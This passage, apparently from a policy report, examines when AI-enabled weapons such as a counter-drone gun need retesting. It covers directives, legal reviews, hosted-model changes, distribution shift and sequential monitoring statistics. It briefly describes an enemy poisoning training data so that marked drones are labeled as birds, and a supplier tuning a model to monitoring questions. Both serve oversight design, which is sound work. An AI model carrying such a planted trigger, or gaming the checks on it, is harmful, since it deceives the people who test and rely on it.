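Operating states are also a poor guide to the effects of retraining. After an update, the gun still moves from searching to tracking when the classifier finds a drone, but the classifier now counts a different set of images as drones. An official who looked only for new states would miss this change. The phrase "other relevant changes" gives testers a basis for looking further. The directive also requires monitoring to identify when a change in design or environment calls for more testing to maintain confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended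 engagements.

Some changes need approval from senior officials as well as a test. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any autonomous weapon that the directive does not exempt, first before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review only if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval, so a new algorithm does not by itself require one. If the officials defined that scope vaguely, it would cover almost any update.

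An update can call for a retest without requiring this review. The gun is exempt because it is a semi-autonomous weapon. If an update let it fire at drones by itself while a soldier watched and could intervene, it would become an autonomous weapon. It would remain exempt, because the directive does not require the review for supervised weapons that defend occupied installations against time-critical or saturation attacks by objects such as drones. But the update would be about as strong a reason for a new operational test as a software change can be, because it would add an operating state in which the gun opens fire by itself. The review would be required if a later update removed the supervision or let the gun select people as targets, though the Deputy Secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

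A replacement for the 2023 text was due in September 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Anyone relying on the paragraphs described here should first check for a newer version. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a bill in June that would put the existing review process into law. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee draft that would instead order the department to revise the directive and include requirements for "rapid revalidation" of such systems.

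### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare." The article does not mention modifications, which leaves open when a modified weapon counts as a new one.

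The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons applies broadly to modified weapons. It covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons that are modified after passing a review. Taken literally, the guide would require a new legal review every time a classifier is retrained, which no army with monthly updates could manage.

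A more practical test is whether the change could alter the answer to a legal question that the earlier review settled, such as whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target. If the retrained classifier misses more drones, the airfield is in greater danger, but the gun is no less lawful. Lawyers need to review the gun again if the classifier begins to label crewed helicopters as drones. They should also do so when an update adds people to the list of targets or lets the gun fire by itself, since the earlier review may have relied on the soldier's judgment.

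The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires them for the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and sets no minimum size for a modification. On its face, the directive goes further than Article 36. Its legal review requirement also applies to the gun, which is exempt from senior review. A legal reviewer will often need regression test results broken down by type of object, so the program should run the test before the review.

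### What counts as a significant change

A program can define a significant change by what was altered. For the gun, the changes that require a retest might include a new sensor, new training data, any change in the parameters and a new model. Such a list is easy to apply, and anyone can use the change log to check an update against it before the update reaches a unit.

The repaired image-shrinking routine is not on this definition's list, but it cut recognition to 75%. The program could extend the list to everything between the lens and the soldier's screen, but the list would then no longer separate important changes from trivial ones, such as a new typeface on the display.

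The alternative is to define a significant change by its measured effect on behavior. Before release, testers replay the same raw recordings through the old and new versions. The change is significant if the recognition rate falls by more than five percentage points, either overall or for any one drone model. This rule would catch both the bad bug fix and the retrained classifier's weakness against the fourth drone. The many updates that make no difference would pass with little effort.

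Comparing the old and retrained classifiers on stored recordings can miss the effects of poisoned training data. Suppose an enemy adds pictures to the new training set that show drones with a particular painted mark, labeled as birds. The retrained classifier performs as well as before on the stored recordings because none of them shows the mark, but any drone with the mark can fly past the gun. The comparison can also miss problems that no enemy caused. If the recordings contain no snow, it cannot detect a loss of performance in snow.

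For ordinary updates, the decision to hold a new trial should still depend by default on the measured effect of the update rather than on which part of the software changed, because troops depend on what the system does. But this works only where the recordings used in the comparison represent the conditions of use. A sensible rule would therefore also require a new trial, whatever the scores, after a few specific changes: a new sensor, a new operating state, a replacement model, or training data from a source that the testers have not checked. After any other change, a failed comparison would prompt a decision on whether to hold a trial, and the size of that trial would depend on the results of the comparison.

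### Changes approved in advance

If developers expect to retrain the classifier every month, officials can agree beforehand on which updates to allow and which tests each must pass. The most developed civilian example comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers normally have to apply again before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed them to submit a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make the changes it describes without a new application.

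In guidance published in December 2024 for medical devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changes contain three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, and what results the update must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The manufacturer cannot use the plan to make a change that falls outside it or fails the protocol.

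A plan for the gun might allow developers to retrain the classifier on new images of the four known drone models, without changing the camera or the classifier's design. The operational test agency would run each retrained version on the gun's own computer, using recordings the developers had never seen. To pass, a version would have to recognize at least 88% of drones overall and 85% of each model, with false alarms on no more than 5% of harmless objects. The retrained classifier that recognized only 70% of one model's drones would fail, despite its higher overall score. One unit would use a passing version for two weeks before the others received it, and every gun would keep the old version ready. The plan would not cover a fifth drone model, a new camera or automatic fire.

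Directive 3000.09 does not establish such plans, but its senior review could serve a similar purpose. An approval continues to cover changes within its scope, so officials could describe in it the permitted updates and the tests that each must pass.

The comparison with medicine is limited mainly because an enemy, unlike a tumor, can adapt to a software update. An opponent can study which drones get through and send more of them, so acceptance tests may be out of date within months. A weapons plan therefore needs an expiry date, and it should lapse early, as soon as a new type of threat appears.

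Evidence is also harder to obtain for the gun than for medical devices. A hospital can often check a scan against a later biopsy, but a drone that got past the gun may leave no record of what it was. Many medical devices can be judged largely on stored scans, whereas the gun's performance depends on tired soldiers who have seconds to react. Each update could pass tests on recorded data while the crews' performance slowly worsened, so the plan should require a trial with troops after a set number of updates.

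The FDA is independent of the companies whose plans it authorizes. A weapon's developer may be a private company, but the weapon's buyer, tester and user all answer to the Secretary of Defense, and the program manager drafts the triggers for retesting. Advance approval of changes would therefore need a signature from someone outside the program, such as the head of the operational test agency. Otherwise, the manager would be authorizing the program's own future changes.

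### Models that a supplier hosts

All of these arrangements depend on the program knowing about the change, and it may not know if the model is hosted. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the military system sends it data over a network and receives an answer. The supplier can retrain the model, compress it to save money, rewrite its hidden instructions or add a filter without touching any military equipment or changing the model's name.

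In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. These models are now very old, and the task has no military use, but test results for the March version would not have been valid for the June one.

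Under Manual 5000.101, test organizations work with the program manager to shape contracts so that they obtain access to several things:

- the developer's configuration management network, which records versions and changes, and its computing environment
- training and validation data
- the models themselves, including their design and trained parameters
- the training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's reported performance
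- documents on safety and on the assurance of software and hardware

With that access, testers could see a new version in the developer's records and compare it with the old one. But the manual does not require the supplier to announce a change in advance or keep the old version running. It also excludes generative AI, the kind of model suppliers most often host, so its contract provisions don't cover the models for which testers most need them.

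Directive 3000.09 fills only part of the gap. Its rule on testing after changes applies no matter who makes the change, so it includes a supplier's update to a model inside a weapon. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so a hosted model that merely recommends targets to a headquarters could fall outside it. The House draft would extend the department's policies to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force.

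The safest arrangement is for the government to keep a copy of the model on its own computers and install updates only after testing them. If a supplier will not allow this, the contract should commit the supplier to a named version, require perhaps 60 days' notice of any change and give testers early access to the replacement. The supplier should also attach a version number to every answer, so investigators can later tell which model produced it.

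Testers can check whether the supplier has changed the model by sending it the same few hundred questions every day and comparing its answers with earlier ones. Because generative models often vary their wording between runs, testers should compare the number of correct answers rather than the exact text. The supplier should not know which questions are used, because it could tune the model to them. Testers may be able to detect a change this way even when they cannot tell what changed.

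Keeping a fixed version has drawbacks: it misses security repairs and improvements, suppliers eventually retire old models, and the department has a 30-day target for deploying new ones. A program could accept faster updates for a model that drafts maintenance reports. For a model that helps a crew decide whether to fire, each new release from the supplier should prompt a decision on whether to retest, and the crew should keep using the tested version until that decision is made.

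## Changes in environment, mission or threat

Even if no file on the counter-drone gun has changed since testing, the gun may be used in conditions the tests didn't cover. Its unit may move to a snowy coast, take on a different task or face an enemy who has bought new drones. A log of software versions won't record these changes, so program staff have to look for them in deployment orders, weather records, intelligence reports and the gun's own recordings.

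### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data from its training or tests. In the notation used here, *x* is an input, such as a camera image, and *y* is its correct label, such as "hostile" or "harmless". Any of three quantities can change. P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, P(y) describes how common each label is, and P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is the chance that a label is correct for a particular image.

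When P(x) changes, the mix of images changes but the correct label for each image stays the same. Bad weather is the usual military example. Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting platform, identified about 60% of objects correctly overall but fewer than 30% in conditions such as poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon data that Air Force Times cited in March 2026. Human analysts identified 84% correctly. An overall figure like Maven's depends on how much of the data comes from bad weather. For example, a model that got 66% right in good conditions and 30% in bad ones would average 60% on a test where a sixth of the images came from bad conditions, but 48% in a region where half did.

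When P(y) changes, drones and birds look the same as before, but the proportion of drones is different. A gun moved from a front-line base to a quiet port will encounter far more harmless objects for every hostile one.

When P(y|x) changes, the same image calls for a different label. Suppose only farmers near the airfield fly a certain shop-bought quadcopter, and the classifier has learned to label it harmless. If the enemy starts dropping grenades from the same type of quadcopter, that label becomes wrong. A US missile strike in February 2026 shows how much harm an outdated label can do. The missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The school had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence,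 according to Air Force Times. Former military officials blamed people for the error, not AI, but a model that relied on the old labels could make the same mistake.

The three forms overlap. Suppose a hostile drone and a harmless bird are equally likely to appear as a blurred dot. If the share of objects that are hostile falls from half to one in twenty, so does the chance that the dot is hostile. The change in P(y) has therefore also changed P(y|x) for that image. Researchers usually count only cases like the quadcopter, where the meaning of an image changes for some other reason, as the third form.

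Separating the three kinds of change still helps because each calls for a different response. After a change in P(x), testers need results from the new conditions. After a change in P(y), they can often recalculate performance from the old results. After a change in P(y|x), they first have to correct the labels in the test data. Otherwise, a classifier that labels the quadcopter harmless would pass.

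### When only the mission changes

Suppose the gun's crew originally switched it on only when a radar station warned of an attack. Half of the objects in the camera's view were hostile, as in the gun's initial test. The commander then orders the crew to keep watch with it all day. The airfield, camera and software stay the same, but now only one object in twenty is hostile.

The classifier's recognition rate (90%) and false-alarm rate (5%) also stay the same, so more than half of its alarms are now wrong, as in the earlier airfield example. For any mission in which a share *p* of objects is hostile, the share of alarms that are right is:

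0.90 × p / (0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

| Share of objects that are hostile | Correct alarms per 1,000 objects | False alarms per 1,000 objects | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The change of mission alone has cut the share of alarms that are real drones from about 95% to about 49%. To restore the 95% share, the program would have to reduce false alarms from 5% of harmless objects to about 0.26%, or one in 380. The initial test included only 200 harmless objects, too few to distinguish a rate that low from 1%. Raising the classifier's cut-off would remove some false alarms, but the gun would also miss more drones.

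Repeating the recognition trial here would waste money, because it would probably produce 90% and 5% again. The testers need to test the crew's behavior instead. Soldiers who find that half of their alarms are false may hesitate before firing, and no calculation can predict by how much. A change of mission can therefore justify an operational test with troops even when the classifier doesn't need a new test. Hostile drones would have to be as rare in the test as on an ordinary watch, or the crew would stay more alert than crews normally do.

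### How far is the system from its tested envelope?

The tested envelope is the range of configurations, conditions, missions and threats that earlier tests covered. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems requires testers to define the full operational space and to collect evidence on performance across it. The manual also suggests, without giving a formula, judging a test by how closely its data match the operational environment, including whether the same combinations of features appear in both.

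The simplest method is to keep a list of tested conditions. For the gun, the list would include daylight, summer, desert and four drone models. An officer can compare a new posting with the list in minutes. But the list doesn't show which conditions were tested together. If later trials add a clear night and a snowy day, the list will include both "night" and "snow", though nobody has tested the gun on a snowy night. The list also omits anything the testers didn't think of, such as glare from wet ground.

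Testers can find gaps such as a snowy night by counting the combinations of conditions they have covered. Suppose the program describes each engagement by light (day or night), weather (clear, rain or snow), background (sand, forest or sea) and drone model (four types), which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 full combinations. The initial test used all four drone models, but only by day, under clear skies and over sand. It therefore covered four of the 72 combinations and 15 of the 53 possible pairs of conditions, or 28% of the pairs.

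Each trial includes six pairs at once, so a well-chosen set of 12 trials would cover all 53. It would still leave out at least 60 of the full combinations, so it could miss a fault that appears only when one drone model flies at night over forest. Coverage also measures only what testers tried, so a combination counts as covered even if the gun missed every drone.

Statistical distance uses the data themselves. Suppose 80% of the test images were bright, 20% were dim and none were dark, while the images from service are 30% bright, 30% dim and 40% dark. One common measure, the *total variation distance*, adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result:

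½ × (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.40) = 0.50

A distance of 0 means that the shares are identical, and 1 means that the two sets have no category in common. Another measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the service data from the test data, is infinite here because the test contained no dark images. An infinite value draws attention to a completely new condition, but the divergence would also be infinite if only one service image in a thousand were dark.

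A computer can calculate such distances every day without a record of what each object really was, so it will miss a change in what the same images represent. When the enemy adopts the farmers' quadcopter, the images may look the same as before, in which case the distance stays at zero. Rare threats also have little effect on the distance. If one object in 50 is a new drone that the classifier never recognizes, and nothing else has changed, the total variation distance is at most 0.02. A harmless change in the color of the sand could produce a much larger distance.

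The program also has to get the data back from the field. The National Academies warn that many forward units will lack the fast connections that commercial monitoring systems rely on. It would make sense for the gun's own computer to calculate the distance and send back only the result and a sample of the most unusual images.

None of these measures shows how much performance has fallen, and some unfamiliar conditions are easier than the tested ones. A large distance is a good reason to run a quick check on recorded images, but it is not enough by itself to justify a full trial.

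### The Air Force's 2021 example

The best-known American account of such a failure comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. He described an experimental target recognition program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him as saying the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

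The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, although people often retell the result as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson said only that the program had performed well under the original conditions, and the article gives neither its earlier accuracy nor the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this account doesn't show how much the angle mattered. Simpson was describing a test, though Air Force Times later placed the failure "in real conditions".

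One general's spoken recollection is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but it is more useful as a warning about monitoring. Some programs might plan to watch for a drop in the model's confidence, since this doesn't require knowing what the objects really were. Simpson's model was "confidently wrong", so a low-confidence alarm would probably not have gone off. A list of tested conditions would have shown that the sensor and the angle were both new.

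### Enemies look for untested conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, will deliberately exploit the conditions in which a classifier works badly if it can. The retrained classifier described earlier recognized 91% of drones overall but only 70% of one type. If an opponent sends only that type, the overall rate falls to 70% even though the gun hasn't changed. How often each type appeared in the past is therefore a poor guide to how often it will appear in the future, and an enemy has good reason to try whatever the testers left out.

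An enemy can time attacks for weather that a system handles badly. According to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Russian forces in late 2025 waited for thick fog before sending armored vehicles forward, because most Ukrainian drones still had daylight cameras. The tactic worked for a few weeks from October. Ukraine then fitted many drones with thermal cameras, and Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the year. According to the article, the cameras caused the drop, though other factors may have contributed.

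### How fast countermeasures appear in Ukraine

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI on Ukrainian drones mostly does narrow jobs, such as tracking a target and steering the final approach when jamming cuts the link to the operator. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones received AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

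One of the longer-range drones, the US-made Hornet, entered use in spring 2026. In late May pro-Russian bloggers began to report trucks painted with zebra stripes to confuse the drones' AI, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Within weeks RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, found a truck with a different, swirling pattern. The stripes therefore appeared within about three months of the Hornet. The response would look much slower if measured from 2025, when AI arrived on short-range drones.

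None of these reports measures how well the paint works. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck look different from those in the classifier's training images. He said developers would need thousands of new images to retrain it, and the Russians could then change the pattern. His laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that such tactics will spread as AI takes over more of the work from human operators.

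Paint alone may not defeat every system. Ukraine's defense ministry says its software uses shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys (Euromaidan Press, 2026). If so, stripes would disguise the texture but leave much of the shape and heat detectable. However, before the striped trucks appeared, the head of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of targets because of camouflage, though this is one manufacturer's estimate.

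Wider evidence on drones suggests a similar pace. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by CEPA, said the cycle of new drones and new defenses takes two weeks to three months. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians, describes innovation cycles measured in weeks. These estimates include changes to radios, cables and airframes, so they don't measure the pace of countermeasures to AI alone. The painted trucks are consistent with this pace, but they are a single case.

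Changes in enemy drones can also expose counter-drone defenses to conditions they were not tested in. The first Russian Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module appeared in combat in June 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Russia was equipping its Geran drones to navigate by stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams. If jammers stop fewer drones, more will reach the guns. A gun tested against two drones at a time might then face six, even though nobody has changed the gun or designed anything to defeat it.

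The clearest figures on how quickly interception rates can change are for jet-powered drones. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of those Russia launched at the beginning of summer 2026 escaped interception. By early December, Ukraine's General Staff was reporting that it intercepted 77.4% of them. A commander who relied on the rate from one season would have been misled in the other.

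This pace is a serious problem for retest deadlines. The earlier example of a usable trigger allowed up to 90 days before a trial began, about as long as the slowest cycle Bendett describes and six times as long as the fastest. By the time the trial began, the enemy might have moved on to another drone. A unit at a peacetime airfield may face much slower change, so a program could set one deadline for peacetime and a much shorter one for units in combat.

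### Act on intelligence, or wait for the effect?

Suppose an intelligence report describes a new enemy drone that resembles a gull. The program could test the gun against it immediately or wait until crews start missing drones.

Waiting for measured failures before retesting avoids false alarms, but by then the failures may already have caused damage. In the earlier example, a measurement trigger was met only after the classifier had missed about 20 drones. An enemy can also hold back a new design until its most important attack.

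Acting on every report would be expensive, because enemies are always developing something and many reports are vague or wrong. An enemy could also exploit the rule by painting a few trucks and letting bloggers photograph them, which would cost far less than the full trial it prompted.

The official rules allow either approach. Instruction 5000.98 lists a new threat among the purposes of a follow-on test and doesn't require the threat to have already done damage. Under the AI manual, the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security oversees intelligence support for acquisition and advises the test director on the intelligence needed for testing. Neither document makes an intelligence report a trigger for retesting.

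A test prompted by a possible new threat is worth holding if the chance that the threat is real, multiplied by the loss that an early warning would prevent, exceeds the cost of the test. Suppose a report suggests that a classifier may miss a new drone, and an early warning would prevent $5 million in losses. A full trial costing $2 million is worthwhile only if the report has more than a 40% chance of being right. Replaying images of the drone through the classifier might cost $20,000, which would require only a 0.4% chance, or 0.8% if the replay detected only half of real weaknesses. The calculation assumes that the program could act on a bad result, for example by posting an extra lookout.

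So intelligence should trigger a cheap check, and the result should decide whether to consider a trial. For the gun, the rule might read:

When intelligence staff confirm a new drone, marking or tactic from wreckage, recordings or two independent sources, the operational test agency runs images of it through the classifier within seven days. If the classifier recognizes fewer than 80% of them, or if nobody can obtain realistic images, the agency's commander decides within another seven days whether to hold a trial.

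Testers would need synthetic images of drones that nobody has filmed. The National Academies recommend investing in tools that generate such images, partly because they could help developers respond faster to emerging threats. But a synthetic image of a gull-shaped drone may get wrong the details the classifier relies on, so a pass on synthetic images deserves less trust than a failure. The program should also keep its measurement trigger, because some new threats will reach the airfield before any intelligence report describes them.

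## Measured decline in performance

A drop in a counter-drone gun's hit rate may be the first sign of an unreported threat. The Department of Defense lists observed degradation among the grounds for a follow-on operational test, but a crew's results can also drop by chance. A rule for when to retest has to separate real declines from chance ones, and it will sometimes mistake one for the other.

### The tested level, the acceptable level and the alarm threshold

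People who discuss degraded performance often confuse three numbers. The first is the level found in testing, which is 90% for the counter-drone gun because its classifier recognized 180 of 200 hostile drones. The second is the lowest acceptable level, a military judgment about how many unrecognized drones the airfield can cope with. It might be 80% if the enemy sends ten drones at a time and the guards can stop two without the gun. The third is the alarm threshold, the result at which someone acts, such as fewer than 85 of the last 100 drones being recognized.

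The rate measured in testing is an estimate. With 200 drones, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 85% to 93%. If the true rate was 86% during testing, an alarm may go off in service even though the gun's performance has not declined. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives further reasons for caution, including models' sensitivity to small changes in input, which makes it harder to generalize from any one test.

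An easy mistake is to set the alarm threshold at the acceptable level, as the earlier example of a usable trigger did with its limit of 80 out of 100. If the true recognition rate fell to exactly 80%, that trigger would fail to fire 56% of the time, because that many samples would still contain 80 or more recognized drones.

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when performance has not declined. A *missed decline* occurs when a check raises no alarm even though performance has already become unacceptable. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of encounters, between the decline and the alarm. A stricter threshold reduces missed declines and delay but increases false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each error.

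The table assumes a 10% chance that recognition has fallen to 80% by a given check, and $1 million in damage if the program misses the decline. The last two columns show the average cost of errors per check, first if each alarm leads to a $20,000 replay of recordings, then if it leads straight to a $2 million trial.

| Alarm if the classifier recognizes fewer than | False alarms at a true rate of 90% | Missed declines at a true rate of 80% | Cost of errors with a replay | Cost of errors with a trial |
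|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 0.08% | 56% | $56,000 | $57,000 |
| 85 of 100 | 4% | 13% | $14,000 | $85,000 |
| 88 of 100 | 20% | 2.5% | $6,000 | $359,000 |

The most sensitive of the three thresholds is the best choice when responding to an alarm takes few resources, but by far the worst when it takes many. A program therefore can't choose a sensible threshold until it has decided how it will respond to an alarm.

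The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated checks. At 4% per check, a gun whose performance never declines has a 56% chance of setting off at least one alarm over 20 checks, each with 100 new drones.

### A sequential test of the gun

If the first 30 test results are already very poor, waiting for 100 wastes time. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding after every observation whether to stop or continue. The Department of Defense encourages this general approach in Instruction 5000.98, which treats improved sequential testing as critical to planning tests efficiently.

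Each scored encounter with a confirmed hostile drone is a hit if the classifier recognizes the drone and a miss if it doesn't. The test uses these results to compare two hypotheses, that the gun still recognizes 90% of drones or that it has degraded and recognizes 80%. The program accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (α = 0.05) and a 10% risk of failing to detect a real decline (β = 0.10).

A hit has a probability of 0.80 if the gun has degraded and 0.90 if it is healthy, so it slightly favors the healthy explanation. A miss has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, so it is twice as likely from a degraded gun. Taking the logarithm of each ratio turns the evidence into scores that an officer can add up:

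Score for a hit: ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

Score for a miss: ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693

It takes almost six hits to cancel one miss. The officer adds the scores until the total reaches one of two limits:

Upper limit, "degraded": ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.890

Lower limit, "healthy": ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.251

The limits follow from the chosen risks. Any series of results that ends exactly at the upper limit is 18 times as likely from a degraded gun as from a healthy one, because ln 18 = 2.890. The test should reach that limit for 90% of degraded guns, so it will also reach it for 90% / 18 = 5% of healthy ones. Similarly, the test should reach the lower limit for 95% of healthy guns, so it will also reach it for 95% × (0.10 / 0.95) = 10% of degraded ones.

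The officer stops the test and declares the gun healthy if it recognizes the first 20 drones, or unhealthy if it misses the first five. Most tests take longer, and their average length is the average final total divided by the average change in the total per encounter. Wald's approximation assumes that the total ends exactly on a limit, and *Sequential Hypothesis Test with Online Usage-Constrained Sensor Selection* (2016) makes the same assumption in a similar derivation.

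| | True rate 90% | True rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average change per encounter | 0.90 × (−0.118) + 0.10 × 0.693 = −0.0367 | 0.80 × (−0.118) + 0.20 × 0.693 = +0.0444 |
| Average final total | 0.05 × 2.890 + 0.95 × (−2.251) = −1.994 | 0.90 × 2.890 + 0.10 × (−2.251) = +2.376 |
| Average number of encounters | about 54 | about 54 |

A test with a fixed sample size and the same two error risks would need roughly 100 encounters. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) recounts the proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no other test with equal or lower error risks has a smaller average sample size at the two levels. That proof applies to exact limits, but Wald's formulas only approximate them.

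The approximation is imperfect because the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. For example, five straight misses add up to 3.47, which is above the limit of 2.890. The true averages are therefore a few encounters higher than 54. According to Fischer and Ramdas, Wald's limits also don't guarantee each risk separately. For the gun, the false-alarm risk could be as high as 5.6% or the miss risk as high as 10.5%, though their sum cannot exceed 15%. A program that needs a guarantee on both can use ln(1 / α) = 3.00 and ln β = −2.30 instead, though the test will be slightly longer.

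A gun whose true hit rate lies between the two levels takes longest to judge. At about 85.5%, the effects of hits and misses on the total cancel out on average, so a verdict takes about 80 encounters on average. Either verdict is tolerable in this case, because the gun is worse than in its earlier test but still above the acceptable level.

### Monitoring that never stops

The sequential test assumes that the gun's recognition rate stays the same throughout, and it stops once it reaches a verdict. A gun in service might perform well for two years and then decline. If the officer ignored the lower limit and kept adding to the total, successes from the good years would offset later failures. The total would average about −18 after 500 encounters at 90%. If recognition then dropped to 80%, the total would take roughly another 480 encounters to reach the upper limit.

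A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + s(n)), starting from W(0) = 0

Here *s(n)* is the score for encounter *n*, −0.118 for a hit or +0.693 for a miss, as before. The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a chosen threshold *h*. *W* stays near zero while the gun performs well, so a decline starts to show almost immediately, however long the gun had been performing well. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that a slight variant of this rule has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate. This holds when observations are independent and their probabilities before and after the change are known.

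Any such chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough, so a 5% false-alarm risk no longer makes sense. Statisticians instead use the *average run length*, the average number of observations before a false alarm. For the gun, standard approximations give an average of (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0367 encounters before a false alarm, and (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / 0.0444 encounters to detect a fall to 80%. These approximations ignore jumps past the threshold, so the real figures are somewhat higher, and a program should check its own figures by simulation.

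| Threshold *h* | Encounters before a false alarm | Encounters to detect a fall to 80% | Delay at 80 drones a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 440 | 46 | 7 months |
| 4 | 1,350 | 68 | 10 months |
| 5 | 3,900 | 90 | 14 months |

The best threshold depends on how often the gun encounters drones. At an airfield with 80 encounters a year, *h* = 4 gives a false alarm about every 17 years, and a program might accept more frequent false alarms to detect a decline sooner. At a front-line base with 20 encounters a day, the same threshold gives a false alarm about every ten weeks. Raising it to 5 increases that interval to more than six months and delays detection by only about a day.

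Larger declines show up sooner. When recognition fell from 90% to 50% in the earlier example, the quarterly count revealed the drop only after about 20 missed drones. A CUSUM chart with *h* = 4 would signal it after about 15 drones, of which the classifier would have missed seven or eight. This would require the officer to score each drone as soon as someone confirmed it, not at the end of the quarter.

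An experiment with medical models shows the same trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing methods for clinical risk models, ran a CUSUM chart on 48 simulated data streams covering 16 diseases, each with a shift introduced partway through. At the lowest of three thresholds, the chart detected 41 shifts with an average lag of 1.46 windows of data, but gave 59 false alarms. At the highest, it detected 38 shifts and gave only 11 false alarms, but the average lag rose to 2.87 windows. These averages exclude undetected shifts. Each window had a size of 1,200, and it would take 15 years for that many hostile drones to appear at the quiet airfield.

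### Four hard cases

**Rare use.** A missile battery that fires twice a year would need 27 years to supply 54 encounters. It can still detect a collapse in performance, because a sequential test that compares 90% with 50% gets more information from each result and needs only about half a dozen encounters. To detect smaller declines, a program can pool results from many batteries, but this can hide one bad battery. Troops can also practice against friendly targets, which give quick results but may not resemble what the enemy flies. No statistical method can estimate a reliable rate from four shots, so if none of these options is possible, the program needs event and calendar triggers.

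**Encounters that depend on each other.** The calculations treat every drone as a separate piece of evidence. If fog hides seven of the ten drones in one raid, the total rises by about 4.5, and a chart with *h* = 4 signals an alarm after a single evening. That alarm is mostly due to the fog and provides very little evidence about the gun's general condition. Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where *m* is the number of drones per raid and *r* is the correlation between their results. With raids of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 54 encounters are equivalent to only about 15 independent ones. Xie and colleagues list dependence over time and between sensors among the main ways modern data depart from the classical theory. The simplest remedy is to score each raid as one event. A program with plenty of recordings can instead set *h* by replaying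 whole raids in random order and counting the false alarms.

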